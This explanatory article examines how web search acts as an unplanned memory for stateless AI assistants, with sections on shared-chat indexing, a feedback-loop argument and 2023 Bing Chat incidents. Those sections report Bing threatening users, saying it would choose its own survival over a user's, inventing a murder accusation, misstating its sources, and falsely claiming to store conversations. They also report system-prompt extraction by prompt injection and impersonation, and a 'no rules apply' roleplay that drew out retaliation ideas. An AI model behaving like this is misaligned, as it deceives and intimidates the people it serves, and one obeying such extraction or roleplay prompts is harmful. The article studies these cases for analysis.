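# Web Search as an Unplanned Memory for AI Assistants

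## How an assistant with no memory answers a question

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on language models, programs that take in a text and compute how it is likely to continue, one word or part of a word at a time. A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. But the large assistants can search the web, which contains accounts of what assistants have said and done, including screenshots, news reports and complaints by the people involved. An assistant that finds one of these accounts can describe its own past without remembering it.

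Suppose a user who has switched off every memory setting opens a new conversation, gives their full name and asks whether the assistant has heard of them. The assistant correctly answers that the two of them argued last week about a quotation it had made up, and that the user was sharp about it. The most likely explanation is that the user posted the argument online and the assistant has just looked it up. Microsoft's Bing Chat did something similar in February 2023 when the student Marvin von Hagen asked what it knew about him.

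### Four places where the past can sit

Engineers call such a model stateless. Its weights, the billions of numbers that the provider adjusts in training and then freezes, do not change while people use it, and it carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. It is easy to apply the word too broadly. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) uses it only for the frozen weights and describes two opposite mistakes. Some people think a chat assistant keeps a growing record of every conversation, and others think each reply starts from nothing. Both groups overlook the product around the model. Lin distinguishes three kinds of memory in a working system: weights, context and product memory. The open web is a fourth place where an assistant can look for information.

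Lin calls what a model's weights retain a lossy and biased compression of the training text, so a model may have absorbed the gist of a much-discussed event and nothing of a small one. xAI (2025), the company behind Grok, tells its users that the model no longer consults its training data once training ends. New information enters the weights only when the provider trains again, which gives public accounts of a conversation a slower path to an assistant, the training route. A page becomes part of the text used to train a later model, and that model may then produce something about the event without searching. xAI trains Grok mainly on public information, including web pages, and X, the social network on which Grok also runs, may give xAI public posts and users' exchanges with Grok for training unless users opt out. But a provider has to gather the text, filter it, train on it and release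 the result, so an assistant is very unlikely to have learned about last week's argument this way.

The context is all the text the model can use when it writes a reply. It normally starts with the provider's standing instructions, called the system prompt, followed by the conversation so far and anything the software has fetched. The context serves as a short-term memory of limited length within one conversation, because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one. A new conversation starts without those messages.

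Product memory is a store of past conversations or facts about the user that the provider builds on purpose and ties to an account. The software picks out items that look relevant and copies them into the context.

The open web is also outside the model and reaches it through the context. Engineers call the fetching step retrieval. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, use a shopping list to explain what an outside store does. The list doesn't change the shopper's memory, but it lets the shopper recognise items on the paper, which is easier than recalling them. They are describing purpose-built memory systems, but a searchable web page does the same job for an assistant, whether or not anybody meant it to.

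### One search-assisted reply, step by step

When the user in the earlier example types their name, the software assembles a context from the system prompt, any product memory that is switched on, and the user's message. The model's first output can be a request to use a tool, here a search engine, instead of an answer. The software then carries out the request. The user does not have to ask for a search. ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, and X likewise lets Grok choose whether to search public posts and the wider web.

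The request contains a query, often in different words from the user's. OpenAI gives the example of a biotech researcher who wants the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein found on some immune cells. ChatGPT might first send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", review the results, and then send a narrower query, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025". The researcher never mentioned CHS-114, one of these drugs, so the first results presumably supplied the name. A search for a person can work the same way. If a query for the person's name turns up one post that mentions an argument with a chatbot, the assistant may search for that argument next.

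The search engine returns a ranked list, typically with an extract from each page. OpenAI ranks results by several factors meant to favour relevant and reliable pages, and warns that the results can still be incomplete, outdated or wrong. A post about a famous person's old argument with a chatbot would be ranked against thousands of other pages about them, but one widely shared post could be most of what there is to find about someone with hardly any presence online.

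The software then places the extracts in the context, and the model writes its answer. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given all the text so far, the software selects one, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. Write s for the system prompt, m for whatever product memory supplies, u for the conversation, r for the retrieved text and θ for the weights. The probability of a reply y, made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, is then the product, over every position t from 1 to n, of the probability of the token at that position:

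p(y | s, m, u, r; θ) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | s, m, u, r, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

The software can change everything to the left of the semicolon from one conversation to the next, while θ stays the same. The effect of r can be large. Lin cites a test on FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, in which adding search results to the prompt raised the factual accuracy of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, by 32.6 to 49.0 percent relative to the same model with identical weights but no search results.

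### Reading about a conversation without recalling it

Last week's argument did not change θ. The assistant's description of it comes from r, as a description of last night's football results would. It looks like recall mostly because the reply is in the first person. For example, the system prompt names the model Grok, the retrieved page reports what Grok said, and the model writes "I said." The model answering now may not be the one that had the argument, since a provider can put a new model behind the same product name. The model also has no memory of the argument to check the page against, so a forged screenshot can produce the same fluent "memory" as a faithful one.

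Retrieved text can affect a reply's tone as well as its content, because the same calculation produces both and uses everything in the context. System prompts depend on this. Lin traces the familiar "assistant voice" to long, cautious system prompts and to settings that favour the most likely words, and adds that neither is intrinsic to the model. Users can also change the tone. According to xAI, a user who tells Grok to be "unhinged" may get objectionable and offensive replies, and one who asks for a wizard gets wizardly language. A model's persona, the character it presents through its name, tone and stated attitudes, therefore depends partly on the text in its context. The rest comes from training. Lin stresses that the later rounds of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, change the same weights that hold its knowledge.

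A page about a quarrel enters the same calculation, so if it quotes the assistant being curt with this user, a curt reply becomes somewhat more likely. The mechanism alone doesn't determine how strong this effect is, and only experiments can measure it. A news report doesn't give the model a direct instruction, as "Be unhinged" does, and a model thoroughly trained to be courteous may describe the old quarrel and stay pleasant.

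### Product memory in late 2026

The obvious alternative explanation for the user's experience is product memory, which by late 2026 is a standard feature, available in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI and Grok. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) found that company policies on personal data vary considerably. Many services, though, let people see what the company has stored and delete particular items.

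OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources ChatGPT may draw on. ChatGPT may also use the name on the account when its chat-history setting is on, so an assistant that knows a user's name has not necessarily looked the user up. Meta AI saves details on request and sometimes unprompted, and Meta shares them across a person's linked accounts. Claude's memory leaves out sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics by default, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

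Users can turn memory off in most of these products, but the default varies. Anthropic turns it on for individual plans and off for Team and Enterprise plans unless an owner enables it; users can pause memory or erase it. Memory was also on by default when Google introduced it in the UK, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, and anyone can turn it off. Grok's users could delete single memories or disable the whole feature from its launch in 2025, according to The Decoder's *xAI adds memory feature to Grok chatbot for personalized responses*, and Tech Dev Notes' *Release notes summary (2026-06-13)* (2026) lists memory editing among later additions. ChatGPT also offers a temporary chat with an "Unpersonalized" option that uses neither memory nor custom instructions, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

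Deleting memories is more complicated. In both ChatGPT and Claude, a memory can remain after the chat it came from is deleted, so the user has to delete the two separately. In Gemini, deleting a past chat stops the assistant from personalising with it, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Switching off Copilot's memory leaves existing entries in place until the user deletes them. Meta warns that Meta AI may still mention a deleted detail if it came up in a recent chat. Claude can also search past chats, a separate feature with its own switch. Anthropic notes that a conversation held with memory off stays in the chat history, where Claude can still find it later. A user who is certain that the assistant had no memory to draw on may therefore be wrong, and this is worth ruling out before concluding that the information came from the web.

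### Why the web stays open when memory is off

Even when a user gets all of this right, switching off product memory empties only m and leaves r unchanged. Microsoft gives Copilot users one switch for saved memories and another for web search, and neither controls the other. Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature draws on a person's own data in other Google products. Google says that when a user disconnects an app from the feature, Gemini can still use public information from services such as Google Search and YouTube. OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT's web search without signing in, in which case there is no account memory to switch off.

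The search does not need the account either. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT passes no account information or IP address to outside search providers, and in company and university workspaces, queries sent to Bing carry no user or account identifiers. This is a sensible privacy measure, but it does not prevent a search on a name the user has typed into the chat, because the name is part of the question.

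However, memory can influence search. With memory on, ChatGPT may use stored details to write a better query. If a vegan in San Francisco asks about nearby restaurants, for example, it may search for vegan restaurants in that city. A stored employer or home town could also help it identify the right person among several with the same name. With memory off, ChatGPT has to base the query on the conversation and a rough location.

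Users can look beneath a reply for the source of a remark. ChatGPT may show web citations there, and when it has used personal context, it may also list the past chat or saved memory it used, although OpenAI cautions that this list can be incomplete.

Product memory is also tied to an account, while a web page is tied, at best, to a name. A stranger who asks about the user by name can get the same page about the quarrel, and someone else with that name may be blamed for it. An assistant from a rival company can read the page as easily as the assistant that took part. The user can't delete the page through a memory setting and has to ask whoever published it to take it down.

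## How a conversation becomes a page that the assistant later reads

A conversation has to pass through four steps before an assistant can find it again. Someone publishes the exchange or a description of it. A search system indexes the page, which means it stores the text so that later queries can match it. A later query retrieves the page. Finally, the model treats the page as being about itself or about the person now typing. If any step fails, the assistant answers as though the conversation had never happened, so the chance of a return is a product of four probabilities:

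P(return) = P(published) × P(indexed | published) × P(retrieved | indexed) × P(attributed | retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given that the previous step has happened". All four probabilities differ hugely from one conversation to another.

### Publication

In the most familiar route, a user posts a screenshot of a strange or infuriating exchange with an assistant, other people repost it, and sometimes a journalist writes about it.

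Share links are easier to count than screenshots. Nolan (2026) explains in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* that an assistant's share button typically makes a snapshot of the conversation at its own web address, which the user can send to a friend or a small group. People also often post these links on X, Reddit and Discord. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations from share links to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. They found the links by searching the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, for addresses in the share-link format.

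Some assistants also reply in public. Anyone on X can tag Grok in a thread and get an answer that other users can read. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, took a 10 percent random sample of the replies in which users tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true" during January and February 2026. The sample held 47,899 queries, which implies about 8,000 a day for this one kind of request. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, gathered 182,707 public threads involving Grok and found that users often ask it to settle political disputes. Open hostility seems much rarer than debate. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, used a language model to sort 169,137 prompts by purpose, which classed 12.5 percent as debate and only 0.4 percent as harassment.

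Agents, which are models that can act through tools, can publish without anyone asking them a question. Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum built for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Two months later it had 2,364,747 posts and 14,283,289 comments, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). People can post there too, so agents may not have written all of them.

### Indexing

A public page is of little use to an assistant until a search system has a copy of its text. Reports in 2025 showed that search engines had been indexing shared chats on a large scale. ChatGPT users could choose to make a shared conversation discoverable, and the option carried a disclaimer about search results. Even so, Google indexed more than 4,500 of these conversations, according to Nolan (2025) in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*. OpenAI soon withdrew the option,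 which its security chief called a "short-lived experiment", as Morris (2025) reported in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*.

Later counts were much higher. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reported that nearly 50,000 conversations had disappeared from Google's index, and 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* described a researcher's scrape of about twice as many. The totals probably differ because each came from a different search or scrape.

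Search engines had indexed even more Grok chats, over 370,000 by August 2025. xAI's software had published the share links on Grok's website and left them open to search engines, and the share button, unlike OpenAI's, gave no warning. eWeek's *Grok AI's Share Feature Exposed Thousands of User Chats on Google* (2025) reports that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo had all indexed the chats. Bing matters here because ChatGPT sends some of its searches there.

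In July 2026, Reddit users found a search phrase that brought up shared Claude chats on Google. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* reported at least 200. Anthropic replied that it gives search engines no list of shared chats and that nobody can discover a link unless a user shares it. *Ever shared a Claude chat?* (Horne, 2026) took this to suggest that users had posted the links publicly. A search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages by following links, could then have found them. *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* (Southern, 2026) found that Anthropic's settings kept Google from seeing the instruction not to index the pages.

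Other kinds of record are harder to assess. A screenshot is an image, so a text search will usually find it through its caption or the discussion around it. Grok can search posts on X directly, without waiting for an outside search engine. Forums often block crawlers. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) tried to download the 396,670 different pages that ten search-assisted models had cited and retrieved only 58.3 percent, with failures concentrated on forums and question-and-answer sites. But the models had cited those pages, so a site that blocks a researcher's crawler can still appear in an assistant's answers.

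### Retrieval

An indexed page has no effect until a query matches it. The most likely queries contain the user's name, the assistant's name, or both. For example, a user may look themselves up or ask why Grok said something outrageous last week.

A search for a person's name would miss many of the leaked share links because the name isn't on the page. The ChatGPT conversations that reporters first found on Google did not directly identify their users, according to Morris, though several contained details that could help someone work out who they were. Some of the Claude chats did include names and addresses, and a post in which someone complains about an assistant under their own name is even easier to match.

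The kind of page an assistant finds also depends on the product. Yan and colleagues counted 40,624 references to X among the sources listed in shared Grok conversations, more than three times the 12,507 to Wikipedia. Perplexity's most cited source was English Wikipedia, followed by Reddit. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that Perplexity's models tend to cite YouTube, social media and community blogs, while OpenAI's tend to cite mainstream news. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) also found that OpenAI's models cite more news. A quarrel may therefore be easier to find through ChatGPT if it reached the newspapers, and through Grok if it stayed on X.

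Among the 25 websites that AI search cited most often in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), government sites received 33.0 percent of the citations and social media 8.8 percent, while news outlets hardly appeared. These figures cover questions of every kind. Social media should make up a larger share of the citations in a search for a private person who argued with a chatbot, because government sites rarely discuss such arguments.

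### Treating the page as its own past

The model still has to connect the page with itself or with the user, mainly by name. A name in the system prompt can link the page to the assistant, but the link to the user is weaker because anyone can type somebody else's name.

A model may also react to its own writing when no name is attached. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) gave models text to read and measured the entropy of their output, which is low when a model puts most of the probability on a few possible next tokens. Models that had been through the later rounds of training showed lower entropy after text they had generated themselves than after text from other models, even when every model was playing the same pirate or scientist. The paper also varied the persona within a single model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Entropy was lower when the same persona wrote and read the text, and lowest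 when that persona was the default assistant.

This is a change in statistical confidence, and a model could show it without writing "I said that". A news story that quotes two sentences from a model the provider has since replaced would contain very little of the current model's style. In practice, the change probably comes mostly from the name on the page.

Users often can't tell which page shaped a reply. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4 percent of Grok's fact-checking answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches.

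### Most conversations are never published

The most serious objection to calling the web a memory is that almost no conversations end up on it. According to Morris, ChatGPT was about to reach 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so the roughly 100,000 indexed chats amount to one for every 7,000 weekly users. The share of conversations is even smaller, because most regular users have had many. This leaves out screenshots, but even if there were a hundred times as many screenshots as indexed chats, there would be only one for every 70 weekly users.

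An invented example shows how far the odds depend on the conversation. Take an ordinary private chat. Suppose there is a 0.001 chance that anyone publishes it, a 0.5 chance that a search engine then indexes the page, and a 0.05 chance that a later query about the user retrieves it:

0.001 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.000025

That is one chance in 40,000. Now take a famous dispute that newspapers have already covered, and a user who asks about it by name:

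1 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76

The famous dispute is about 30,000 times as likely to come back. Both figures leave out the final step, in which the model connects the page with itself or the user. Including that step could only lower the figures.

The objection therefore holds for most people's conversations, but not for a small number of well-documented ones. A user who posts a screenshot of a quarrel raises the first probability to 1, and may be especially likely to ask the assistant about it later. Even with the tiny probability for private chats, the invented numbers would produce 17,500 returns if 700 million people each had one such chat and later asked about themselves once.

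### Branwen's argument: a memory weighted by virality

The few conversations that end up on pages the assistant later reads are far from a random sample. The writer Gwern Branwen based an argument on this in February 2023, soon after Microsoft released Bing Chat to its first public users. Much of the discussion at the time was about "Sydney", the codename and persona that kept appearing in the chatbot's replies.

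As far as Branwen knew, Bing Chat was the first powerful public language model with live access to a fast search engine that covered social media. Earlier systems had used web text collected in advance, or their makers had kept them secret, so the search results contained nothing about the model itself. Search engines had once taken weeks or months to refresh their indexes, but social media had pushed them to index new posts within hours. A popular tweet about Sydney could therefore reach Bing almost immediately. Branwen called this a long-term memory in which "your engrams get weighted by virality", where engrams are the physical traces that memories leave in a brain.

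The next part of the argument is a feedback loop. People share the strangest and most hostile replies, and news coverage spreads them further. When a user then asks Sydney about Sydney, the search adds descriptions of those replies to the context, and the model imitates them. People then share the new replies too. Branwen said the likely result was strange role-playing and self-fulfilling prophecies, and noted that Bing was already retrieving Branwen's own comments about it.

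Branwen also thought that Microsoft could not easily undo this. Even if Microsoft changed the current model and removed every mention of Sydney from its own training text, the right search would still bring up pages from which a model could reconstruct the persona. Other companies' models could also pick it up through search or training. Branwen expected this to take little text, because the original model would not have produced the behaviour unless it was already fairly probable. On this view, retrieved text can change how a model behaves as well as supply it with fresh facts, and Branwen compared retrieval to downloading unsigned code from strangers on the internet and running it with full privileges.

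The argument depends partly on how Microsoft had trained the model. Branwen guessed that Bing Chat ran on an early version of GPT-4, which Microsoft later confirmed. He also guessed that the model had received little or no reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings reward some replies and penalise others. Without this training, a model mostly continues in the manner of the text before it, so an odd context produces odd replies, which make the context odder. ChatGPT, which had been through this training, tended to return to its normal manner. The loop should therefore be weaker in an assistant whose training keeps its manner steady, though Branwen's reasoning alone can't establish how much weaker.

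The claim about virality fits screenshots and news stories well, since people pass these on because they are striking, but conversations shared by link seem to be milder. When Yan and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on their collection, it flagged 2.9 percent of users' messages and 3.2 percent of the assistants' replies. The figures for WildChat, a collection of chats that users had agreed to let researchers log, were 6.05 and 5.18 percent. Yan and colleagues think that people mostly share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable. But the quarrels that do get shared may well show the assistant behaving badly too, since on all five products more toxic user messages tended to get more toxic replies, with correlations of roughly 0.45 to 0.66.

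Most of what assistants publish themselves attracts little attention. Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok reply appeared on users' screens 44 times and received no likes, reposts or replies. Migliarini and colleagues estimated that Grok's posts drew 8.3 percent fewer likes and 37.5 percent fewer replies than human replies in the same threads. Moltbook's early activity included a lot of posting with little engagement, according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026). Assistants would almost never see this material again if search results depended on virality alone, but a search for an unusual name can find a post that nobody liked.

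### When a record grows and when it dies out

Branwen's loop keeps itself going only if each page leads, on average, to at least one more. Let k be the number of later replies that a page shapes, and q the fraction of those replies that someone publishes as new pages. Each page then yields R new pages:

R = k × q

Epidemiologists use the same kind of number to judge whether an infection will spread. In an invented example, each page shapes 200 replies and people publish 1 percent of them, so R is 2. One page leads to two more, those two lead to four, and the tenth round alone adds 1,024 pages.

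Now suppose that people publish only 0.2 percent of the replies. R falls to 0.4, and the record dies out. Counting the original, the expected total is:

1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67 pages

With 200 replies per page, a record multiplies if people publish more than 0.5 percent of the replies and fades if they publish fewer. A fairly small change in how often people post a reply can therefore determine which happens.

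Real records could not keep doubling for long. Search results have only a few top places, so k falls as pages about the same dispute multiply. If all the pages on a dispute can together shape only 20,000 replies per round, a 1 percent publication rate adds at most 200 new pages per round, however many already exist. q also falls, because the tenth screenshot of the same odd behaviour is less interesting than the first. R is also only an average. If the number of new pages follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 2, about one record in five still dies out by chance.

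Grok's replies on X are public from the start, so q equals 1. The record then grows if each reply shapes more than one later reply on average. The low readership of most replies suggests that few of them do, but a handful of widely read ones could account for much of the average. Outsiders can't measure k directly because they would need the provider's logs of which pages its assistant retrieved and what it then wrote.

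### How the web differs from product memory

Product memory is much less prone to this kind of growth, because a stored detail returns only to the account holder's conversations and nobody else can repost it. Product memory and web search also differ in who controls them.

| | Product memory | Public records on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes to it | The provider's software, drawing on the user's chats, and the user | Anyone, including the user, journalists, bystanders and other AI systems |
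| Whose conversations it covers | Those of one account holder | Those of anyone whose exchange somebody has published |
| Who can delete from it | The user, through the product's settings, and the provider | Whoever runs the page; a search engine can drop its listing, but copies may remain elsewhere |
| What confirms who wrote the words | The provider's own record of chats under that account | Often nothing; a share link on the provider's site is better evidence than a screenshot |

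Public records can last a long time. After Google dropped the shared ChatGPT conversations, Digital Digging found 110,000 of them in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, and 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* described a larger set there from several assistants. Many of the Claude links from July 2026 still worked after they disappeared from Google's results. Ordinary posts can also last. In August 2026, Wack and Warren could still retrieve 88.5 percent of the posts that users had asked Grok about at least five months earlier.

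As a memory, the web is least reliable about who wrote what. A share link on the provider's own site is good evidence that the assistant produced the text, but it may not show who the user was or whether they had asked the assistant to play a villain. Screenshots and written accounts aren't good evidence even that the assistant produced the text.

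## Bing Chat in 2023 and Grok in 2025: assistants that found records of themselves

Microsoft's Bing Chat (in February 2023) and xAI's Grok (in July 2025) both gave replies that drew on published accounts of what they had said before. Outsiders know about these cases mostly from users' screenshots, so the strongest cases are those where the searches are visible or the provider has explained what happened.

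### Marvin von Hagen asks Bing for its opinion of him

Microsoft announced Bing Chat on 7 February 2023 and opened it to people on a waiting list. Within days Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, got the chatbot to print its system prompt by using a prompt injection, a message worded so that the model treats it as an instruction from its makers. On 9 February Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Munich, got much the same text by posing as a developer at OpenAI, which had supplied the model, and posted it on Twitter (now X). The rules in the prompt barred the chatbot from disclosing them or its codename, Sydney. Microsoft later confirmed that the rules were genuine.

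Five days later, according to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023), von Hagen was joking with friends about what AIs probably thought of each of them and decided to ask Bing. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced one version of the exchange in full in *Bing*. Von Hagen gave his name and asked, "What do you know about me, and what is your honest opinion of me?" He then asked whether it was more important to Bing to keep him from changing or manipulating its rules or to avoid harming him.

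Bing displayed two searches, for "Marvin von Hagen" and "Bing Chat". Its reply began with his university, his student project and his 503 Twitter followers. It then said that he had recently tweeted its rules and seemed to have hacked it through prompt injection, and that this made him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety". The reply, which ended with a smiling emoji, also said that Bing's rules mattered more than not harming him, that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first, and that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again.

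Time printed a different reply. In it, Bing calls von Hagen a threat to its "integrity and confidentiality" and says it respects his achievements but does not appreciate his attempts to expose its secrets. The surrounding sentences also differ, which rules out a copying error. Von Hagen's (2023) tweet announcing the result quotes "integrity and confidentiality" next to two lines that appear in Willison's version. He probably asked the question more than once and got different wording each time, but in both versions Bing calls him a potential threat because of what he had done with the rules.

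A third phrase, "a threat to my security and privacy", comes from a later conversation. Fox Business' *Microsoft AI chatbot threatens to expose personal info* quotes Bing accusing von Hagen and Liu together of hacking its prompt, and Futurism reports that von Hagen posted a video of the exchange. By then he was goading Bing; according to BigDATAwire (2023), he asked whether it knew that he might be able to shut it down, then told it that it was bluffing. Bing replied that it could report his IP address, block his access and flag his account as a cybercriminal's. When he asked whether his survival mattered more than its own, it said it would probably choose its own.

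### Where the accusation came from

Bing almost certainly got the facts in the first exchange from the web. According to the leaked rules, the model's internal knowledge stops sometime in 2021, and von Hagen's tweet was five days old. The follower count is also hard to explain any other way, since he had not typed it.

The hostility is harder to trace, because much of the reply's vocabulary was in the context before Bing searched. The question mentioned harm and manipulation, and set the rules against von Hagen's safety. The system prompt called the rules "confidential and permanent", a phrase the reply repeats. The prompt also lists three ways to handle a harmful request: perform the task with a disclaimer, summarise the search results harmlessly, or do something similar but harmless. Bing recited this list to von Hagen almost item by item, right after promising not to harm him unless he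 harmed it first. The search results added a name and an incident. Even without finding the tweet, a model that had been told its rules were permanent and then asked to choose between them and the user might well have chosen the rules.

One commenter on von Hagen's forum post, *Sydney (aka Bing) found out I tweeted her rules and is pissed*, argued that the response had an older source. In this view, the model had matched his question to science fiction in its training text, where conflict between humans and machines is a stock plot. Another commenter replied that an imitation of fiction can still have real effects. The two comments don't really contradict each other, since the first is about the origin of the words and the second is about their possible effects.

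Microsoft's explanation that Bing was most likely to go wrong in long sessions of 15 or more questions fits this exchange badly. The reply in Willison's post was evidently the first in its session. It opens with "Hello, this is Bing", and under the leaked rules, Sydney was to introduce itself with "This is Bing" only at the beginning of a conversation.

### Ben Thompson finds the same tweet and gets a calmer answer

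Ben Thompson (2023), who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had tried and failed to reproduce other people's strange conversations by copying their prompts. After seeing von Hagen's tweet about the threats, he asked Bing, "What do you know about Marvin von Hagen?" The answer mentioned the university, the student project and the tweet about Sydney's rules. Thompson asked whether the tweet bothered it. Bing said it didn't, and that it appreciated von Hagen's curiosity. It described him as friendly and intelligent and said it saw no evidence of malicious intent in his tweets or profile. It said that if he did harm it, it would tell its developers and would not seek revenge.

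Within a day or so of the first exchange, Bing found the same incident and gave a friendly answer to a differently worded question. This is the closest the reports come to a controlled comparison, but the change could have causes other than the wording. Thompson was asking about a third person, replies vary by chance, and Microsoft may have altered the product in between. Even so, the comparison is evidence against the idea that reading the tweet was enough to make Bing hostile to its author.

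Thompson eventually got Bing to talk about revenge by telling it to pretend that it was Sydney and that no rules applied. It wrote several paragraphs about how it might retaliate against von Hagen, but the text vanished before Thompson could take a screenshot. In a new session, he asked about Kevin Liu and how an AI that was the opposite of Bing would "teach Kevin a lesson". Bing suggested that such an AI might give Liu false information, insult him or hack him back, and added that this would only make things worse. Over the next few messages, it named the imaginary AI Venom. When Thompson asked what embarrassing information Venom might have, Bing guessed that Venom would call Liu a bad hacker with no friends and no future, and said that this would not be a nice thing to say. Bing was describing a villain at Thompson's request, so its answers are very little evidence of how it would have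 treated Liu.

When Liu himself asked Bing how it felt about his attack, it said it felt "a bit violated and exposed" but also curious, and that it had no hard feelings towards him, according to WebJosh's *Bing chatbot says it feels 'violated and exposed' after attack*.

Thompson also found that searches tended to end the Sydney persona, which complicates Branwen's argument about virality. Bing was much more likely to return to its ordinary manner when its latest answer came from search results, and Thompson then had to coax Sydney out again. The retrieved text did change the model's behaviour, but here it made the model duller. Both effects may be real, because Branwen had in mind searches about Sydney, which would bring back pages full of Sydney's outbursts, while other searches mostly bring back ordinary prose.

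### An article about one outburst leads to another

Benj Edwards of the technology site Ars Technica reported Liu's attack on 10 February 2023. On 13 February a Reddit user wrote that Bing had turned hostile when given that article to read. Edwards repeated the experiment, got a similar result and published a second article on 14 February, under a headline in which Bing Chat "loses its mind". In *Notes from Bing Chat*, Willison (2024) lists both articles, followed by a 15 February tweet in which Telegraph journalist Gareth Corfield joked that he was beginning to worry about Edwards' safety.

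Corfield had asked Bing about the second article. Bing replied that it had not lost its mind or revealed any secrets, and that the screenshots were fake. Harrison Dupré reported in *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist* that it then called Edwards "the culprit and the enemy" and a liar. She describes Corfield's question as fairly simple but does not quote it or list any searches.

So within about a day, a report of one hostile reply had become the material for another, which singled out the report's author. This is the loop that Branwen described, but people kept it going. The Reddit user and Edwards supplied the first article themselves, so Bing did not have to find it, and Corfield asked about the second because he knew what had happened with the first. We can't tell from these events whether the loop would have continued among users who had never heard of the quarrel.

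A reporter for Tom's Hardware then asked Bing about all the people who had written about it. The reporter used no prompt injection but asked a loaded question: "who has harmed you and what do you want to do about it?" Bing said it could sue, or retaliate if someone harmed it first. It later named Liu and von Hagen, and said that it was not allowed to harm anyone but that both should apologise. It called the Ars Technica article a hoax.

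The reporter asked why Ars Technica was unreliable, and Bing said that Ad Fontes Media, an organisation that rates news outlets, had given it a low reliability score. Bing linked to the rating, in which Ad Fontes had judged Ars Technica reliable. Bing also said that the New York Times scored too low to trust, but its score was 42.47, and Ad Fontes counts anything above 40 as good. If Bing had read the pages it cited, it contradicted them. A model that has already called an article a hoax may keep defending that position whatever the search returns. Much later in the same conversation, Bing acknowledged that people had found a way to get round its instructions.

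### The Associated Press reporter

*Is Bing too belligerent?*, by the Associated Press technology reporter Matt O'Brien, describes a long argument he had with the chatbot on 15 February. Bing became defensive after only a handful of questions about its past errors. It complained about past news coverage of its mistakes, denied making them and threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods about its abilities. When he asked it to explain itself, it compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claimed to have evidence connecting him to a murder in the 1990s. It also said that the AP's reporting threatened its identity and existence.

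O'Brien's article doesn't include his exact questions or any searches. Bing could have found a story about the glitches in AI search that the AP published on 9 February, but he may equally have raised the subject himself. Bing presumably invented the murder or took it from a page about somebody else. The case is therefore good evidence that Bing could be vicious to someone who asked about its mistakes, but much weaker evidence that it had looked him up.

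The end of the article reports that the AP asked Bing to comment on its own behaviour. Bing replied that it did not recall talking to the AP or comparing anyone to Hitler. It called this "a very extreme and unlikely scenario" and apologised in case it had happened. The article was the first to describe the argument, and it includes Bing's comment, so it can't have been online when Bing replied. Von Hagen's tweet, by contrast, had been public for five days when he asked Bing about himself, and Bing found it.

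### Bing reads the commentary on Bing

By about 16 February, the search results also included people's theories about the chatbot. According to Branwen, Bing was retrieving Branwen's own comments and those of Janus, a pseudonymous writer who was experimenting with Sydney. The evidence was screenshots by Janus and others. Branwen warned anyone using Bing's replies to test ideas about Sydney to take this into account for replies after that date.

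That was good advice, because once an assistant can read explanations of its behaviour, its own account of that behaviour is no longer independent evidence for any of them. Suppose Sydney, asked why it behaved so strangely, answered that a feedback loop between its search engine and social media had shaped its personality. This would seem to confirm Branwen's theory, but Sydney could simply be paraphrasing Branwen's comment.

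### An empty box and some invented holidays

Another Reddit user asked Bing whether it could remember their previous conversation. Bing said yes, claimed to store all its conversations and offered to recall the last one, but produced an empty box. When the user pointed this out, Bing said that something must be wrong with its memory and asked the user to remind it what they had talked about. It then said it felt sad and scared. The Washington Post could not verify the screenshots of Bing saying it was scared because it couldn't remember (*Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*). Willison was reasonably confident that the exchange was real because it resembled so many others.

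As far as anyone knows, nobody had published the earlier conversation, so a search could not have found it. The model had no record of it either. But it first answered with a confident yes, and if it had filled the box with a plausible conversation, the user might have believed it.

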